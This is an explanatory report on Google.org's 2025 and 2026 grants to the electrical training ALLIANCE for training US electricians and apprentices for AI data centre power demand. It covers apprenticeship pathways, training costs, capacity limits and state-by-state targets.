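# Google's funding to train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 apprentices for AI power demand

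## What did Google announce, and who is involved?

On 30 April 2025, Google announced that it would help pay to train electricians in the United States. The money came from Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, and went to the electrical training ALLIANCE (etA), a national training body. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the main electricians' union, and the National Electrical Contractors Association (NECA), which represents employers, jointly fund the etA. The grant is meant to help train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices, and Google gave AI as a main reason for it. AI runs in data centres, which use a great deal of electricity, and electricians build both the data centres and much of what supplies them with power.

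In two paragraphs of its blog post *Investing in workforce, energy infrastructure and the policies needed*, Google announced support for "an effort to train" the 130,000 people. etA and its local schools do the training, and Google pays part of the bill. etA would use the money to build AI tools into its curriculum, raise the number of apprentices nationally and give apprentices access to AI Essentials, Google's introductory AI course. The programme aims to enlarge what Google calls the electrical workforce pipeline by 70% within five years, though the company published no baseline for that percentage. Google gave no dollar amount in the post. Reuters first reported a figure, $10 million, in *Google funding electrician training as AI power crunch intensifies*, and the IBEW has since put the first grant at $15.75 million.

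Google announced the funding on Wednesday 30 April 2025. Reuters had the news from the company on a Wednesday and expected Google to release its policy paper, *Powering a New Era of American Innovation* (2025), by Porat, Kurian and colleagues, the same day. The Washington Times (2025) quoted from both the paper and the blog post in a report dated 30 April. However, the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, gave the date as 1 May, and the paper's cover is dated "May 2025". Web copies of the 2025 stories often carry 2026 dates, so it is easy to confuse this first grant with a second, larger one that Google.org announced on 11 June 2026.

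### The parties and what each of them does

Google.org's role is to fund etA, and at least some of the money comes from its AI Opportunity Fund, which started at $75 million. Google introduced the fund in *Our newest investments in infrastructure and AI skills*, which also announced $3 billion of data centre spending in Virginia and Indiana. The fund exists mainly to teach people to use AI, which probably explains why a programme for electricians includes an AI course.

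The recipient, etA, began in 1941 as the National Joint Apprenticeship and Training Committee, which the IBEW and NECA created to develop and standardise training for the trade. Its trustees adopted the name electrical training ALLIANCE in July 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Rebranding and Renaming of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW)* (2015), a bulletin to apprenticeship officials. etA mostly publishes training materials and supports local schools. It writes the only curriculum that both the IBEW and NECA endorse, trains instructors, many of whom know the trade well but have never taught, and helps the schools find applicants. It also offers an "interim credential", described in its *Empowering Connections*, that lets high school and college students cover the first year of an apprenticeship early.

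Classes take place in about 300 joint apprenticeship training centres (JATCs) across the United States and Canada. An IBEW local (a branch of the union) and the area's NECA contractors jointly run each centre. When etA changed its name, the Labor Department told officials in a bulletin that local trustees would still make the decisions about their own programmes. Google pays a national body, but the 30,000 extra apprentices it promised depend on many local admission decisions, which neither Google nor etA makes. etA says more than 350,000 apprentices have completed their training with its local affiliates since the programme began.

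The IBEW dates from 1891, shortly after American homes and businesses began to get electricity. It has more than 900,000 members and retirees, nearly 150,000 more than ten years ago. According to the Union Label and Service Trades Department, its members include inside wiremen, who do the electrical work in buildings, as well as linemen and other public utility employees, so the union covers both the wiring of a data centre and the power line that reaches it. Google helps fund the training system and also hires workers from it through its contractors. Matt Paules, who directs the union's construction and maintenance department, said that the union and Google work together to identify upcoming projects as early as possible, so that the union has time to find enough people for them.

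NECA's members are the firms that employ electricians and apprentices on building sites. Apprentices learn mostly on the job, so the number of places depends on how many trainees these contractors can put to work. In its press release on the second grant, NECA (2026) called itself the voice of a $270 billion industry and listed 118 local chapters. It had put the industry at $130 billion in 2014, so by its own figures the industry has roughly doubled in twelve years, before adjusting for inflation.

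An apprentice is a paid trainee who works for a contractor under supervision while taking classes. The federal government or a state approves registered apprenticeship programmes. A journey-level electrician has completed an apprenticeship and may work without supervision, subject to licensing. Upskilling is further training for people who already work in the trade, so it doesn't increase the number of workers.

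In their paper, Porat and colleagues describe the 100,000 workers Google will help train as electricians who will strengthen their skills, and the 30,000 apprentices as newcomers. Kenneth Cooper, the IBEW's international president, told Reuters on the day of the announcement that the initiative would bring more than 100,000 electricians "into the trade", a claim the paper does not support.

### Why Google cares, and what it asked of governments

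Google needs electrical workers because its software runs on computers that someone has to connect to a power supply. Electricity for a data centre travels from a power plant along high-voltage lines to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Inside the site, it passes through switchgear and backup systems, then along cables to the computers. Electrical workers install and maintain the equipment at every step, and a shortage of them at any step can hold up the rest. When Google made its announcement, Reuters described access to power as the biggest problem for companies racing to develop AI, after nearly 20 years in which American electricity demand had barely grown. A year later, Axios reported in *Google launches $50 million skilled worker initiative* (2026) that technology companies had begun to see that a lack of workers might also become a major bottleneck for AI.

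Four senior Google executives, Ruth Porat, Thomas Kurian, James Manyika and Kent Walker, wrote the policy paper, which presents the grant as part of a larger argument. They argue that AI will raise economic growth, that this growth will need much more electricity, and that the United States currently makes it too slow and too costly to build the supply. They propose 15 "policy opportunities" in three areas: generation, the grid and labour.

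Eight of the proposals are about generating power, and most would make it cheaper or quicker to build advanced nuclear reactors, geothermal plants and gas plants that capture their carbon. Porat and colleagues want federal help with cost overruns at new reactors, a faster nuclear regulator and deadlines for geothermal drilling permits. They also want to keep several energy tax credits and introduce rules that reward data centres for using less power when the grid is under strain.

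Another six proposals concern the grid. In most states a utility earns a fixed return on every dollar it invests, so it has more to gain from building new equipment than from getting more out of the old. The executives propose letting utilities keep part of the savings when they use existing lines better. They also call for faster approval of new transmission lines, longer-term planning, and a regional electricity market in the West. They suggest federal money for new factories to make transformers, which buyers were then waiting three to four years to receive.

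Eight and six proposals make 14, so the labour theme apparently counts as the fifteenth. Porat and colleagues argue that a shortage of electricians "may constrain" construction of infrastructure for AI, advanced manufacturing and clean energy. They describe the Google.org grant and list four steps that governments could take.

The first of the four steps concerns licensing. States set their own rules for electricians, and etA tells its students that exams and qualifications differ between states. An electrician licensed in one state may therefore have to qualify again before working in another. The paper recommends a review of these requirements and more reciprocity, where states accept each other's licences. This is the only one of the four steps that could help quickly, because it lets electricians who are already trained move to where the work is, though it doesn't increase the total number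 nationally.

The other three steps concern training. Google asked governments to promote registered apprenticeships in the electrical trade, encourage more community colleges and universities to develop courses that feed into them, and coordinate partnerships between employers, schools and public agencies so that successful programmes can grow. The apprenticeship proposals match the model that etA already supports, so Google was asking governments to back the same system it had just helped fund.

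These requests are much vaguer than the ones about energy. Porat and colleagues name the statute, the agency and in places the section of the tax code for nuclear fuel or carbon capture, but they name no bill or budget for electricians. Google became more specific in 2026, when Wall, its head of federal government affairs, endorsed about two dozen bills in *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition*. That count includes eight proposals that Google added on 11 June, the day of the second grant. The American Apprenticeship Act is on the list, but most of the other bills deal with AI skills, AI adoption or labour market data and would do little for the supply of electricians.

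### From April 2025 to December 2026

After the national grant Google announced versions of the programme for individual states, and the places tend to be ones where it is also building. In Indiana, Cooper said in a statement that The Electrical Distributor carried, the funding would open apprenticeships in the Fort Wayne, Indianapolis and Michigan City regions. Google had already picked Fort Wayne for a $2 billion data centre. In Texas, Google linked the programme directly to the demand for electrical work that its new energy and data centre investments create, and set a target of more than 1,700 apprentices by 2030. The Texas notice has no date. The main dated steps are these:

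- 30 April 2025: Google announced the first grant to etA and released the policy paper.
- 24 September 2025: The trade press reported the Indiana programme, with $400,000 from Google.org, in The Electrical Distributor's *Google.org Supports the electrical training ALLIANCE* (2025).
- 11 June 2026: Google.org committed $50 million to training in several skilled trades, with the aim of helping to prepare more than 300,000 workers. Its head, Johnson (2026), in *Growing the next generation of American workers*, named plumbers, pipefitters, welders and sheet metal workers alongside electricians. Roughly $20 million of the total was for etA, by the IBEW's account, and this is the second grant.
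- 21 July 2026: Google joined the investment firm BlackRock, the clothing maker Carhartt and the carmaker Ford in a campaign for trades training, which it introduced in Google's *We’re announcing the Alliance for America’s Skilled Trades* (2026).
- 23 September 2026: Google announced a plan with veterans' groups to help 25,000 veterans, service members and military spouses enter the skilled trades, as Revell (2026), in *Google partners with veterans groups to help 25,000 enter skilled trades careers*, reported. The trades include electrician and pipefitter.
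- 2 December 2026: Google announced a $17 billion data centre campus in Columbia County, Georgia, and with it money for the state's IBEW/NECA training centres, which are to train more than 2,700 apprentices by 2030. The sum is $1 million for each centre according to The American Bazaar's *Google plans $17 billion Georgia data center, promises jobs and energy aid* (2026), but accounts differ on whether the million is for each centre or for all of them together.

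## How does an apprentice become an electrician, and what limits the number trained?

Most American electricians learn the trade through an apprenticeship of four or five years. A typical year includes 2,000 hours of paid work and some technical classes, according to *Electricians*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to the occupation. In the system that Google funds, the local joint apprenticeship and training committee (JATC) chooses the apprentices, places each with a contractor and teaches the classes. The JATC for IBEW Local 26, in the Washington, D.C., area, publishes enough about its programme to trace an apprentice's path from application to licence.

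### From application to licence

Local 26 is taking applications for 2027 until 31 December 2026 or until it has sold 4,200. The application fee is $125, according to JATC Local 26's *Inside Wireman “A” Apprentice*. An applicant must be at least 18, hold a high school diploma or its equivalent, and have passed a year of algebra or taken the Electrical Training ALLIANCE's online maths course, under the Office of Apprenticeship's *Revised National Guidelines for Apprenticeship Standards for the Electrical Training ALLIANCE* (2024), which local centres may adapt.

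The applicant then fills in a form about education and work history, and earns points only for claims supported by a transcript, pay stub or similar document. Between February and May, the applicant takes an in-person aptitude test that covers arithmetic, reading, mechanical and numerical reasoning, and paper folding (a test of spatial sense). The centre ranks everyone on the results and sends conditional offers to those near the top, usually in August or later. Applicants who don't get an offer stay on the list for the next cycle. JATC Local 26 tells applicants that many people work for a contractor as trainees while they wait.

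Until early 2026, Local 26 also interviewed applicants and set minimum scores for both the interview and the test. It dropped the interviews and minimum scores when it hired an outside firm to manage applications, a change that JATC Local 26 (2026) said would improve selection and make more people eligible. Other centres can still interview applicants because the federal guidelines make interviews optional. etA recommends a pass mark of 4 on its aptitude test, but another local centre's guide, *Which Program is Right for Me?*, sets it at 5 out of 9.

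A successful applicant works for a contractor that the Local 26 committee picks, and moves to a new contractor every year to see different kinds of work. The apprentice must complete 8,000 hours on the job under a journey-level electrician. The federal guidelines give a rough, illustrative breakdown of those hours, which includes about 2,000 on fitting conduit (the pipe that protects cables), 1,200 on installing and joining wires and cables, 1,000 on lighting, 500 on switchboards and panels, and 100 on transformers.

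Classes at Local 26 total 800 hours. For the first four years, apprentices attend one day every two weeks, year-round, and study etA's curriculum: electrical theory, blueprints, motor controls, transformers, fire alarms and the National Electrical Code, the standard rulebook for safe wiring. In the fifth year, they attend one evening class a week from September to May. The national guidelines treat class time as unpaid, but Local 26 gives apprentices an attendance cheque for each school day they complete.

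Pay rises in six steps, each a percentage of the journey-level wage, which was $59.50 an hour from June 2025. To move up, an apprentice must finish the hours in the current step and, after the first step, a year of school. The rates below come from JATC Local 26's *Inside Wireman 'A' Apprenticeship Program*, and the last column shows the rates multiplied by the hours.

| Step | Share of journey-level wage | Hourly pay | Hours in step | Pay for the step |
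| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | $26.78 | 1,000 | $26,780 |
| 2 | 47% | $27.97 | 1,000 | $27,970 |
| 3 | 50% | $29.75 | 1,500 | $44,625 |
| 4 | 60% | $35.70 | 1,500 | $53,550 |
| 5 | 70% | $41.65 | 1,500 | $62,475 |
| 6 | 80% | $47.60 | 1,500 | $71,400 |
| Total | | | 8,000 | $286,800 |

At these rates an apprentice earns about $287,000 before benefits over the whole programme, an average of $35.85 an hour, or 60% of the journey-level wage. Starting pay differs a lot between locals. The centre that requires 5 out of 9 on the aptitude test starts its apprentices at $17.71 an hour.

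In most states, the last step is a licence exam covering the National Electrical Code and state and local rules. In Wyoming, for example, completing the union programme's job hours and classes qualifies an apprentice to sit the state's journey-level exam. Local 26 works across Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia, so one licence may not be enough there. Under its 2024 contract proposals, a journeyman would need a D.C. licence and a second one from Maryland or Virginia to get paid holidays. Google has asked states to reduce this kind of duplication.

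Someone who accepts an offer from Local 26 in August 2027 would finish the apprenticeship in about 2032, two years after Google's target date, though apprentices do useful work long before then.

### Who pays for the training

Contractors pay for most of the training. They pay the apprentice's wages and, under the union agreement, contribute to a training fund for each hour their electricians work. IBEW Local 26's *Local 26 Inside Wireman Proposed Changes* (2024) proposed a contribution of 91 cents an hour from June 2025 and 92 cents from June 2026. These rates probably took effect, because the wages in the same proposal match those the centre later published. The contribution is about 1% of a journeyman's hourly wages and benefits, which total $87.07.

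Other locals collect similar amounts in slightly different ways. In Los Angeles, employers contribute 86 cents an hour and workers contribute another 65 cents from their pay, according to SCIBEW-NECA's *IBEW Local 11 Inside Wireman's Agreement Rates* (2026). In New York, the rate is 1.55% of pay, or 99 cents on a $64 wage in the Joint Industry Board's *Residential Electrician Wage and Benefit Chart April 2026* (2026).

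Contractors pay towards training for each hour a journeyman works, so a firm with no apprentices still helps fund their training. At 91 cents an hour, an electrician who works 2,000 hours a year brings in $1,820. But a training centre's income falls when there is less work, which is also when contractors have the least use for apprentices.

The Wyoming Statewide Electrical JATC puts a contractor's full cost for each apprentice at $311,600 over four years, according to the *Wyoming Apprenticeship Program Spotlight*. That is about $78,000 a year, mostly for wages, health insurance and pension contributions, with a payment towards training. The figure overstates what training costs the contractor, because apprentices wire buildings for paying customers throughout the four years.

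Teaching costs far less. The St. Louis JATC reports spending more than $2 million a year on some 1,200 apprentices and journeymen, or roughly $1,700 each. The figure is undated and includes journeymen who may only take a short course, so a full apprentice probably costs more. A non-union programme run by one chapter of the Independent Electrical Contractors (IEC) charges its members' employees $2,200 a year in tuition. Judging by both figures, four years of classes probably cost around $10,000. Google's first grant, $15.75 million by the IBEW's count, would pay the whole Wyoming bill for only about 50 apprentices, but could pay for classes for well over a thousand.

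Apprentices pay some of their training costs themselves. In 2016, books, tools and supplies cost apprentices in Tulsa, Oklahoma, $1,000 to $1,200 in their first year, when their pay is lowest. The IBEW reported that the training director there got help with these costs from a federal workforce programme. Veterans may also be able to use their federal education benefits, and the national guidelines commit every training centre to try to get its programme approved for those benefits. Public money therefore mostly supplements a system that employers finance.

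### The four-year programme

In 2023 etA introduced a four-year version of the apprenticeship, with federal approval. The Electrical Worker (2025), the union's newspaper, reported that it has the same 8,000 hours of work on the job as the five-year version but moves more of the classwork online. The federal guidelines now describe this four-year version, which includes at least 720 hours of classes, or 180 a year.

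Greg Greiner, etA's managing director, explained in IBEW's *The Apprenticeship Revolution* that the centres moved lectures out of the classroom to free up time, because they could neither lower standards nor add class hours. Apprentices now watch recorded lectures at home and take online tests before class, so instructors can see who is struggling. In Pueblo, Colorado, apprentices learn the trigonometry for bending conduit at home and spend their two hours at the centre bending it.

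This lets a centre take more people because each apprentice needs less room without lectures and finishes sooner. Greiner said that a centre could go from 50 to 150 apprentices in the same building, and could start new ones at any time of year instead of waiting for a class to form. If a centre keeps 1,000 places filled and nobody drops out, it can admit 200 apprentices a year when training takes five years, and 250 when it takes four.

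The claim about tripling numbers is etA's estimate of what its own product makes possible, and there is little sign yet that any centre has done it. Jacksonville, Florida, has twice as many students as eight years ago, but it had used the new courses for only about two of those years. Adoption is also uneven, with Local 26 still advertising a five-year programme for 2027. Apprentices do seem to want the change. *Inside Wireman Apprentice Retention Study* (Rege, Vestal and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 2,000 of them for etA, and 41% said they would have benefited from flexible schedules such as online classes.

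A faster timetable also requires steadier work. The 8,000 hours come to 1,600 a year over five years, which leaves room for gaps between jobs, but 2,000 a year over four, which is full-time work with no gaps. An apprentice who averages 35 hours a week for 50 weeks a year would need more than four and a half years. The NECA-IBEW Electrical JATC in Portland, Oregon, warns applicants in *Inside Electrician Apprenticeship* that it does not guarantee 40 hours a week. In a survey by Rege and colleagues, more than 70% of apprentices disagreed that they had been repeatedly laid off, so most could probably keep up as long as construction stays busy.

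### Union and non-union programmes

The IBEW and NECA train fewer than half of the country's apprentice electricians. There were about 135,000 apprentices in 2025, according to IEC's *Economic Impact of Merit Shop Electrical Contractors* (2026). Half were in non-union ("merit shop") programmes and 44%, or about 59,000, were in union programmes, with the rest not reported. IEC represents non-union firms and has a reason to stress their role, but its union figure is close to the 52,000 apprentices that the IBEW counted in January 2025.

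IEC has more than 22,000 apprentices, 54 chapters and over 4,200 member firms, according to the *Written Statement of Natasha Sherwood* to a House subcommittee (Sherwood, 2026). The other large non-union body is Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), which covers all of construction and has 67 chapters and more than 23,000 members, according to Construction Executive's *Construction Job Openings Increased by 25,000 in April*. ABC's share of electricians varies by state. In Wisconsin, it trains 47% of electrical apprentices, by ABC of Wisconsin's count in *Merit is the Majority of Wisconsin’s Construction Workforce*.

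An IEC apprentice works the same 8,000 hours as a union apprentice but spends fewer hours in class. IEC's *Apprenticeship Program* lists a minimum of 576 class hours, the federally recommended 144 a year, compared with 720 in the etA guidelines. No union agreement funds the classes, so the programme charges tuition, which the employer often shares or covers. The union system spreads the cost of classes over every contractor who signs the agreement.

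Union and non-union programmes also differ in size. Non-union groups ran 93% of registered apprenticeship programmes across all construction trades in 2025 but had only 31% of the participants, according to an ABC analysis reported by the trade magazine Contractor. If unions ran all the others, the average union programme had about 30 times as many participants as the average non-union one. A small firm may struggle to run a registered programme alone, so IEC offers group sponsorship, in which many employers share one curriculum and one chapter's experience. Nearly 90% of IEC's members have fewer than 100 workers.

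According to Sherwood, non-union programmes take in about two-thirds of new electrician apprentices but have only half of all apprentices. This could mean that they have grown quickly in recent years, or that more of their apprentices leave early. Sherwood also complained that Nevada, Oregon and Washington require new programmes to pass a "needs" test, comply with an equal-wages policy, or both, which can keep non-union providers out. Google's grants to etA go only to the union side, so they don't address this barrier.

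### What holds the numbers down

*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concluded that apprenticeship programmes in the skilled trades would have to grow by at least 50% by 2030 if AI investment follows the highest of its three scenarios. That growth would require more applicants, classrooms, instructors and jobs. A grant to a training body can help with classrooms and instructors, but it can do much less about jobs, which are probably the tightest limit at some of the big centres.

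Applicants don't seem to be scarce, at least in large cities. Local 26 charges $125 to apply and still expects to need a cap of 4,200, and in 2026 it told applicants that it was processing thousands of forms. Its training centre's notices don't give the number of places, so it's unclear how many people compete for each one. The Jacksonville centre turns away people it would like to keep. It offers the best 20 to 40 rejected applicants a course that covers most of the first year's classes, and considers them first when places open up. Advertising for more applicants would do little to increase the number trained at centres like these. Applicants may be scarcer in small towns, and there may be a shortage of applicants who can handle the maths.

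About a third of etA's inside apprentices never finish, and low pay and travel costs are among their main complaints. A grant that paid for tools or petrol might therefore produce more electricians than one that paid for recruitment.

CSIS and etA disagree about classrooms. CSIS wants centres to have high-voltage systems like those in a data centre, and estimates that specialised training facilities cost $5–10 million each. The second grant, roughly $20 million, would build two to four of them. Todd Stafford, who runs etA, argues that most centres don't need a new building. He has an interest in saying so, because etA produces the online courses that would replace the extra space, but the Los Angeles centre supports his case. It has 1,400 apprentices and room for 2,500. CSIS and Stafford are partly discussing different things, since CSIS means equipment specific to AI data centres and he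 means ordinary teaching space. Where a lack of equipment limits training, a grant can easily help, because donors can simply buy the equipment.

CSIS calls the lack of instructors arguably the most acute constraint. A good instructor needs both a journeyman's skills and the ability to teach, but electricians with data centre experience may earn $80,000–$120,000 a year in the field, while instructor posts often offer $50,000–$70,000. The field figure is plausible for a union electrician in an expensive city, since $59.50 an hour for 2,000 hours is $119,000. But the median electrician earned $63,190 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and would lose little or no income by teaching, so the pay gap matters most for electricians with data centre experience.

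According to CSIS, tying programmes to public education budgets keeps instructor pay low. Union centres get most of their money from contractors, so they may be able to pay more, but some are still short of teachers. The Jacksonville centre runs courses in six high schools and colleges but has journeyman instructors in only three, and it has moved its introductory course online. A grant can pay to train new instructors or to record lessons so that each instructor can teach more people. Using a grant to raise salaries is harder, because the centre has to keep paying them after the grant runs out.

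The remaining possible limit is the number of jobs, because an apprentice needs a contractor with 8,000 hours of work to offer, and more classroom space can't replace that work. Los Angeles had 400 apprentices in 2000, 2,200 in 2008 and 1,400 by about 2025. The number rose with the building boom before the financial crisis and hasn't returned to its 2008 level, although the centre now has 1,100 spare places. The most likely reason is a lack of work for apprentices.

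Union agreements limit how many apprentices even a busy contractor can hire. They set a ratio of apprentices to journey-level workers to make sure that someone is there to supervise. Oregon requires every programme to state a maximum ratio, according to NECA-IBEW Electrical JATC's *Standards of Apprenticeship* (2023). If the ratio were one apprentice to two journeymen, a firm with 20 journeymen could take at most ten apprentices. A shortage of experienced electricians therefore also limits how many new ones the trade can train. Neither upskilling nor a grant to etA changes the ratio, because the union and the contractors negotiate it locally.

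Google probably has more influence over this limit as a customer than as a funder of training. Its data centres create some of the work hours apprentices need, and a contractor who knows a site will be busy for several years can take on an apprentice with less risk.

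## What does Google's money pay for?

Google's two grants to etA total about $36 million, according to the IBEW. Some of the money goes to local training centres so they can take more apprentices. The rest pays for changes to the training, including an introductory AI course, virtual reality lessons and leadership training for foremen. Google and etA announced the grants without a budget showing how much goes to each use.

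### How large are the grants?

Figures for the first grant range from $10 million to $15.75 million. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Google's funding "includes a $10 million grant", so there may have been other money from the start. Electrical Review's *Google bankrolls electrician training in the US to meet AI demand* called the $10 million an initial sum. In December 2025, Greg Greiner of etA put the total at $15 million in EC&M's *Google and Siemens Invest in Electrical Training to Support Future Infrastructure Needs*. Six months later, the IBEW said Google.org had awarded $15.75 million in early 2025.

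Google may have added to the grant as it announced new data centres. Porat (2025) said in *Expanding energy capacity, innovation and opportunity in the AI-driven economy*, a speech at an energy summit in Pittsburgh, that Google expanded the grant in July 2025 to train more electricians in Pennsylvania. A month later she called the money for Oklahoma "a new grant", as quoted in Ponca City Now's *Google invests $9 billion to expand Oklahoma data centers*. Additions like these could explain the extra $5.75 million, but Google gave no amount for either state, and the IBEW's date suggests that etA was awarded the full sum at the start. Google, etA and the union haven't published enough to reconcile the two figures. $15.75 million is the better figure to use because it is more recent, it comes from one of etA's two parent organisations, and Greiner's number is close to it.

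The figure of roughly $20 million for the second grant comes only from the IBEW, since neither Google nor NECA gave etA's share of the $50 million for skilled trades when they announced it. The second grant also comes from the AI Opportunity Fund.

Contractors in Washington, D.C., regularly pay 91 cents into training funds for each hour an electrician works. At that rate, contributions for some 20,000 electricians would total about $36 million in one year. Google is paying a similar sum over several years to a system with around 300 training centres.

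Greiner also said that etA would spend half of the first grant on JATCs that Google had prioritised, in areas where the future balance between supply and demand for electrical workers looks worrying. The other half would be spent across all etA's centres, on AI, virtual reality and improvements to training, recruitment, forecasting and leadership. Shared equally, $7.5 million would give each centre only about $25,000, so there is a good case for concentrating it. But concentrating it also gives Google a large say in which areas benefit. Greiner told EC&M that etA often applies for federal and state grants, but that it was new for an industry to approach it with an offer of help.

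The two halves of the first grant don't correspond exactly to adding places and changing lessons, because some of the local money also pays for AI in the curriculum. No similar breakdown is available for the second grant.

### Changes to what apprentices learn

Google offers apprentices access to AI Essentials, its online introduction to generative AI (software that produces text, images and other content on request). The five listed modules cover what AI is and how to work faster with it, write prompts, use it responsibly and keep up with changes. Google lists nothing about electrical work, and the exercises are mostly office tasks, such as brainstorming, organising research, drafting replies to emails and using a chatbot to develop ideas and write material to promote a product.

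The course takes under five hours and ends with a certificate. An earlier version took up to ten hours, according to Google's *Boost productivity and enhance your work*. In the United States it normally costs $49 a month after a seven-day free trial, so a quick learner could finish before paying. Google also gives the course away to people outside the trade, including through free access offered to schools and 15 community colleges in Iowa, as reported in Corridor Business Journal's *Google to invest another $7 billion in Iowa in next two years*. This part of the programme therefore probably costs Google little and saves each apprentice at most $49, if they finish within a month of paid access.

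Under the second grant, NECA and etA plan to arrange the course for more than 70,000 apprentices. US union programmes had about 59,000 apprentices in 2025, so the 70,000 probably includes people who join later. The course takes five hours, less than 1% of the class time in etA's guidelines. It might help an electrician who later writes quotes or manages a crew's paperwork, but it has little to do with wiring a building.

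Google also said that etA would integrate AI tools into its curriculum, without explaining what the tools were. AIwire's *AI Jobs Expand* named three:

- software that helps plan the layout of an electrical panel and work out how much power is needed
- cameras that spot wiring mistakes before the drywall goes up
- programs that monitor heat readings, so that electricians can replace circuit breakers before they overheat

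All three could be useful on a building site, but AIwire gave no source for the list. Google, NECA and etA didn't mention any of them in their grant announcements, so apprentices may not be learning to use them.

The "AI tools" could instead be software that helps people study, such as a tutoring program that explains circuit theory. In her July speech, Porat said the grant would equip more than 100,000 electrical workers with "AI-powered learning tools", and Greiner talked about using AI to modernise training. These statements from Google and etA point more towards study software than towards lessons on equipment used at work, such as a wiring camera. Study software would also suit the centres where apprentices already watch lectures and take tests online.

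Some of the AI may be used by the staff who run apprenticeship programmes rather than in classrooms, since Greiner's list included recruitment and forecasting. Better forecasts of upcoming work could help a centre judge more accurately how many apprentices its contractors will be able to employ.

NECA says that etA will also develop virtual and augmented reality lessons in core electrical skills. Virtual reality uses a headset to show a simulated place, while augmented reality adds images or instructions to the learner's view of their real surroundings. An apprentice could practise on simulated switchgear without risking a shock, and the centre wouldn't have to buy the equipment. This might partly address CSIS's concern that centres lack the high-voltage systems found in data centres, but NECA didn't say which skills the lessons would cover or how many centres would get them. Apprentices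 would still need their 8,000 hours of work on real sites.

The leadership training is for foremen, the experienced workers who run crews. etA will develop and pilot an "AI-driven" version, though NECA didn't explain what the AI would do. The first grant also funded leadership training. Samuel Lacher, who manages NECA's Central Indiana chapter, said in The Electrical Distributor that it would help younger apprentices move quickly into leadership roles and prepare them to run large projects. A good foreman can help a whole crew get more done, even though training one doesn't add an electrician. A trade that takes on thousands of extra apprentices will also need more people to supervise them.

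### Adding places

The money for local training centres is the spending most likely to increase the number of apprentices. Under the second grant, NECA promises direct investment in centres to "unlock" training capacity in 20 states, but it didn't list the states or say what the centres would buy. If etA again sends half the grant to local centres, they would share about $10 million, an average of $500,000 a state. That would pay for equipment, some building work or a few instructors for a limited time, but not for a large new school in every state.

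Johnson, the head of Google.org, described a different use of the second grant, which was to pilot a mobile training centre that would bring extra resources to places with high demand for infrastructure workers. She didn't say how many centres there would be, where they would go or what they would contain. Kuehner-Hebert (2026) repeated the description in *Google.org Announces Support for Electrical Training Alliance and Other Training Organizations* without adding these details.

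The idea is probably something like a workshop on a trailer. This could suit data centre construction because the workshop can move when a project ends, whereas a permanent school may be left with empty classrooms. It could also let several small training centres share equipment that none of them could afford alone. But it would add training places only where a lack of space or equipment limits enrolment.

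Google and NECA emphasised different parts of the second grant. Johnson mentioned only the mobile centre for electricians, while NECA listed the other uses and left the mobile centre out. The two accounts are compatible, but if both are right, roughly $20 million has to cover the mobile centre and everything on NECA's list.

### How the money reaches local centres

Indiana is the best-documented case. Google.org provided $400,000 for three centres: the Electrical Training Institute of Indianapolis, the Electrical JATC of Northern Indiana and the Fort Wayne Electrical JATC. etA said the funding would help the centres increase their capacity by 524 apprentices by 2030. The money would also pay for AI tools in the curriculum and give apprentices access to AI Essentials, so not all of it is for extra places.

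Some of the money goes through Apprenticeship Direct, which WOWO's *Wired for the Future* called a first-year training initiative that the centres would use to expand enrolment. Lacher described it as a "sub-funding initiative", which suggests that etA receives the grant and passes part of it on to the centres. Neither Lacher nor WOWO explained how a centre qualifies or what it may spend the money on.

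Concentrating on the first year makes some sense, because that is when an apprentice is probably least useful to a contractor. But each new apprentice then needs another three or four years of classes. The Indiana grant comes to about $760 for each extra apprentice, less than half what the St. Louis centre spends per trainee in a single year. Contractors will have to pay for most of the training of anyone the grant brings in.

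Google published a training target for Texas but not the amount of funding. According to EC&M, it announced the programme in Midlothian in November 2025, along with plans to spend up to $40 billion on data centres and other AI infrastructure in the state. Google said the programme would train existing electrical workers and more than 1,700 apprentices by 2030, but it didn't name the training centres that would receive money. At the rate of the Indiana grant, funding for 1,700 apprentices would come to about $1.3 million, but this is a rough estimate because Google may have set the amount in some other way.

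The largest state target is in Virginia, where Google's funding is to help local centres build capacity for 2,741 more apprentices by 2030 (Google, 2026). Google announced the funding at the Richmond Electricians' Joint Apprenticeship Training Committee on 11 June 2026, the same day as the second grant. It described the funding as part of its new national commitment to the skilled trades, so the money probably comes from that grant. Google did not publish the amount, but at the Indiana rate it would be about $2 million. It did publish the size of another fund it announced that day, $15 million to help lower household energy bills in Virginia.

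The targets in both Indiana and Virginia are for capacity to train more apprentices. A centre could meet its target by adding space and hiring teachers, even if contractors then took on fewer apprentices than it had room for.

Google has announced support for electrical training in at least six other states. The table lists the amounts and targets that Google or its partners have made public.

| State | Announced | Amount | Apprentices by 2030 |
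| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iowa | May 2025 | $500,000 | More than 700 |
| Pennsylvania | July 2025 | Not given | Not given |
| Oklahoma | August 2025 | Not given | More than 160 |
| Indiana | September 2025 | $400,000 | 524 |
| South Carolina | October 2025 | Not given | More than 160 |
| Texas | November 2025 | Not given | More than 1,700 |
| Virginia | June 2026 | Not given | 2,741 |
| Georgia | December 2026 | $1 million, in total or for each centre | More than 2,700 |
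| Missouri | Undated | Not given | Not given |

The published targets add up to about 8,700 apprentices, less than a third of the national goal of 30,000. Other states may have targets that Google hasn't announced, and some of the growth could come from centres that receive no direct grant. Google's *Skills for Missouri’s Future* mentions investment with etA but doesn't give an amount or a number of apprentices.

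It's often hard to tell whether a state grant adds training places or mainly changes what is taught. In Iowa, Corridor Business Journal reported that the $500,000 programme, run with the Cedar Rapids Electrical Trade Center, would bring more than 700 apprentices into the trade. Business Record reported that the same money would go towards integrating AI tools into training for existing workers and more than 700 apprentices. If Business Record is right, at least some of those apprentices might have joined without Google's help.

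It is also unclear whether Google's money created new apprenticeships in Oklahoma. Governor Kevin Stitt thanked Google for creating another 160 (Morgan, 2025, *Revving up a search engine*), but the programme's stated aim was to "train" existing workers and more than 160 apprentices, who could include people who already had places. In South Carolina, Google said its grant would help add AI tools to the training and prepare more than 160 apprentices. In a longer version of the announcement (Who's On The Move, *Google announces new $9B investment in South Carolina through 2027*), Google also promised to increase the number of apprentices.

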